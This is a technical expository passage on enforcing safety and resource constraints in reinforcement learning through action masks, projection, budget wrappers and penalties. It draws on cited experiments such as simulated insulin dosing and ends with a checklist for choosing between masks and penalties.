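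*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tells the learner how much of the budget remains, so that it can plan how to use the rest. When the budget covers a fixed period, the learner is also told how much time is left, because the same remaining budget calls for different actions early and late in the period.

For the rule that allowed seven shortcuts in ten steps, the wrapper masks the shortcut action once seven have been taken, so every episode is feasible from the start of training. With a penalty of 10, the first updates made violations more common. The wrapper does not determine which seven shortcuts to take, so if some were worth more than others, the learner would still have to learn that an early shortcut can use up budget needed later. This is a credit-assignment problem for the ordinary reward, and a critic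 that receives the remaining budget as input can handle it.

Mguni and colleagues tested replacing the wrapper with a penalty. Their agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours, with a budget of 40 doses, to keep blood glucose in a target range. The penalty version subtracted a penalty with a weight of 0.1 for using insulin and did not show the agent any budget.

| | Doses per day | Time in target range |
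|---|---|---|
| Budget wrapper | 40.0 | 91.0% |
| Penalty in the reward | 82.6 | 96.7% |

The penalised agent used more than twice the permitted doses and controlled glucose slightly better, as expected with more insulin. The comparison covered only one training seed, one virtual patient and one penalty weight. It used soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, rather than PPO or GRPO. A larger weight would probably have reduced the doses. The experiment therefore shows only that a reasonable-looking penalty can leave an agent far over its budget.

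A wrapper also cannot make the learner use its budget well. In the main experiment, over five seeds, an agent that set both types of insulin dose in a single action kept glucose in range only 65 per cent of the time. An agent that first decided whether to give a dose at all reached 91 per cent with the same budget and the same information. In one test episode, the single-action agent gave no insulin for the first six hours while glucose climbed well above the range.

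### What these methods require

All of these methods need a way to judge an action before the agent takes it. A mask needs a rule checker, projection needs a model of consequences, and a budget needs a counter. These checks can take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of building design, where each action refines a plan and checking whether the result meets the design constraints may take extensive simulation. In such cases, computing the whole mask beforehand is infeasible.

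Their alternative is to learn the mask from failed attempts. They argue that a penalty does this poorly because it mixes a fixed fact, whether an action is allowed, with a noisy reward. A learner that records each forbidden action never has to repeat it. In the ten-step example, it would break the rule only once in training, provided the environment reports the violation at step 4. Reboul and colleagues extend this to rules that generalise between states. They assume that every attempt reveals an exact score, which is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the score's sign determines whether the action is allowed. A learner that avoids every action it can already infer is forbidden then makes at most d mistakes. Few real rules come with such a score, but the argument for remembering violations does not depend on it.

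A more serious limit is that a mask can permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. In the four-stop delivery example, a mask that looks one step ahead lets the vehicle visit the fourth customer before the third, after which no feasible route remains. To guarantee feasibility, a mask has to forbid every such action. With two customers left, that means checking two visiting orders, but with 20 left there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Practical checks therefore look only part of the way ahead, as Bi and colleagues' mask does. To prevent dangerously low glucose, Mguni and colleagues used a *predictive shield*, which projects the current trend 30 minutes ahead and blocks a dose if the projection enters the danger zone. Such a shield can fail if its forecast is wrong or its horizon is too short.

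Once the vehicle has made its mistake, the mask forbids every remaining stop. If all four logits in the softmax example become −10⁸, they are equal again, and the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25. The learner then breaks the rule at random, and the code may raise no error. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens when no action is permitted. The budget wrapper falls back on the null action. Chen and colleagues' planner picked the action with the smallest predicted violation, while their projected learner applied its proposed action unchanged. Another option is to end the episode with a penalty.

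Randomness causes a similar problem, because few actions in a random environment are certain to be safe or unsafe. Software can mask actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, but the remaining risks add up over an episode. With a limit of 0.1 per cent per step, an episode of 1,000 steps could still have a 63 per cent chance of a violation.

### When the mask is missing after training

A policy trained with a mask may never learn the rule. In the ten-step example, the mask keeps the gradient for θ₄ at zero, so θ₄ never changes. If someone removes the mask after training, the policy takes the forbidden shortcut half the time. With the shared parameter w, it does so more often than an untrained policy, because training has made shortcuts in general more likely.

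Zabounidis and colleagues found that their strongest network in Craftax earned a return of 45.6 with its action mask and −0.9 without it. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept a good part of their performance without their masks, so the size of the drop depends on the task.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the policy network to predict which actions are valid, so that it could act when the true mask was missing. The true mask still controlled its actions during training. They gave the most weight to prediction errors that would change the policy most. With predicted masks, this weighting gave a return of 43.2 over four seeds, compared with 21.2 for a standard weighting. The extra training also raised the return from 45.6 to 48.8 when the true mask was available. But a learner trained with no mask at all reached 43.9, so the predicted mask helped more by making training steadier than by improving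 the final result. The predictor was right about 99 per cent of the time, which is adequate for a game but too unreliable to enforce a hard constraint.

Lassoued and colleagues propose a simpler method, which adds a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{inv}} \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This term penalizes the probabilities of invalid actions directly. The learner therefore receives the signal without having to try an invalid action, and no other action shares the penalty. The sum must use the probabilities from before masking, because masking sets them to zero. The comparison with random replacement did not test this term.

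### Choosing between a mask and a penalty

Many rules concern the outcome of a whole episode, and no single action breaks them. For example, a bank's customer must not end up worse off, or a finished program must not leak data. Chen and colleagues note that projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when a requirement concerns long-term or random outcomes. Most tasks have several kinds of rules, so it helps to classify each rule separately.

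1. For each rule, find the earliest moment at which software can detect a violation: before the action, just after it, or only at the end of the episode.
2. If the software can check the rule before the action, enforce it there. Use a mask for separate actions, projection for continuous ones and a budget wrapper for totals. The agent that telephones a bank should not be able to dial outside business hours.
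3. Apply the same mask when drawing actions and when computing the update. Log how often the mask leaves no action, and define what happens then.
4. If a complete check would have to look too far ahead, use a partial one and keep a penalty for the violations that get past it. Apply that penalty as soon as the violation becomes unavoidable.
5. If software can detect the violation only once the action has been taken, penalise that action alone. The same applies when the software refuses a language model's command after the model has written it. The refusal enforces the rule, but the tokens of the command are still in the update and would otherwise share the episode's advantage.
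6. For the remaining rules, use a penalty or a multiplier on the whole episode, with a critic and a suitable state to help assign the blame.
7. Find out whether the mask, model or counter will still be there when the policy is in use. If not, train the policy to recognise invalid actions and test it without the safeguard.
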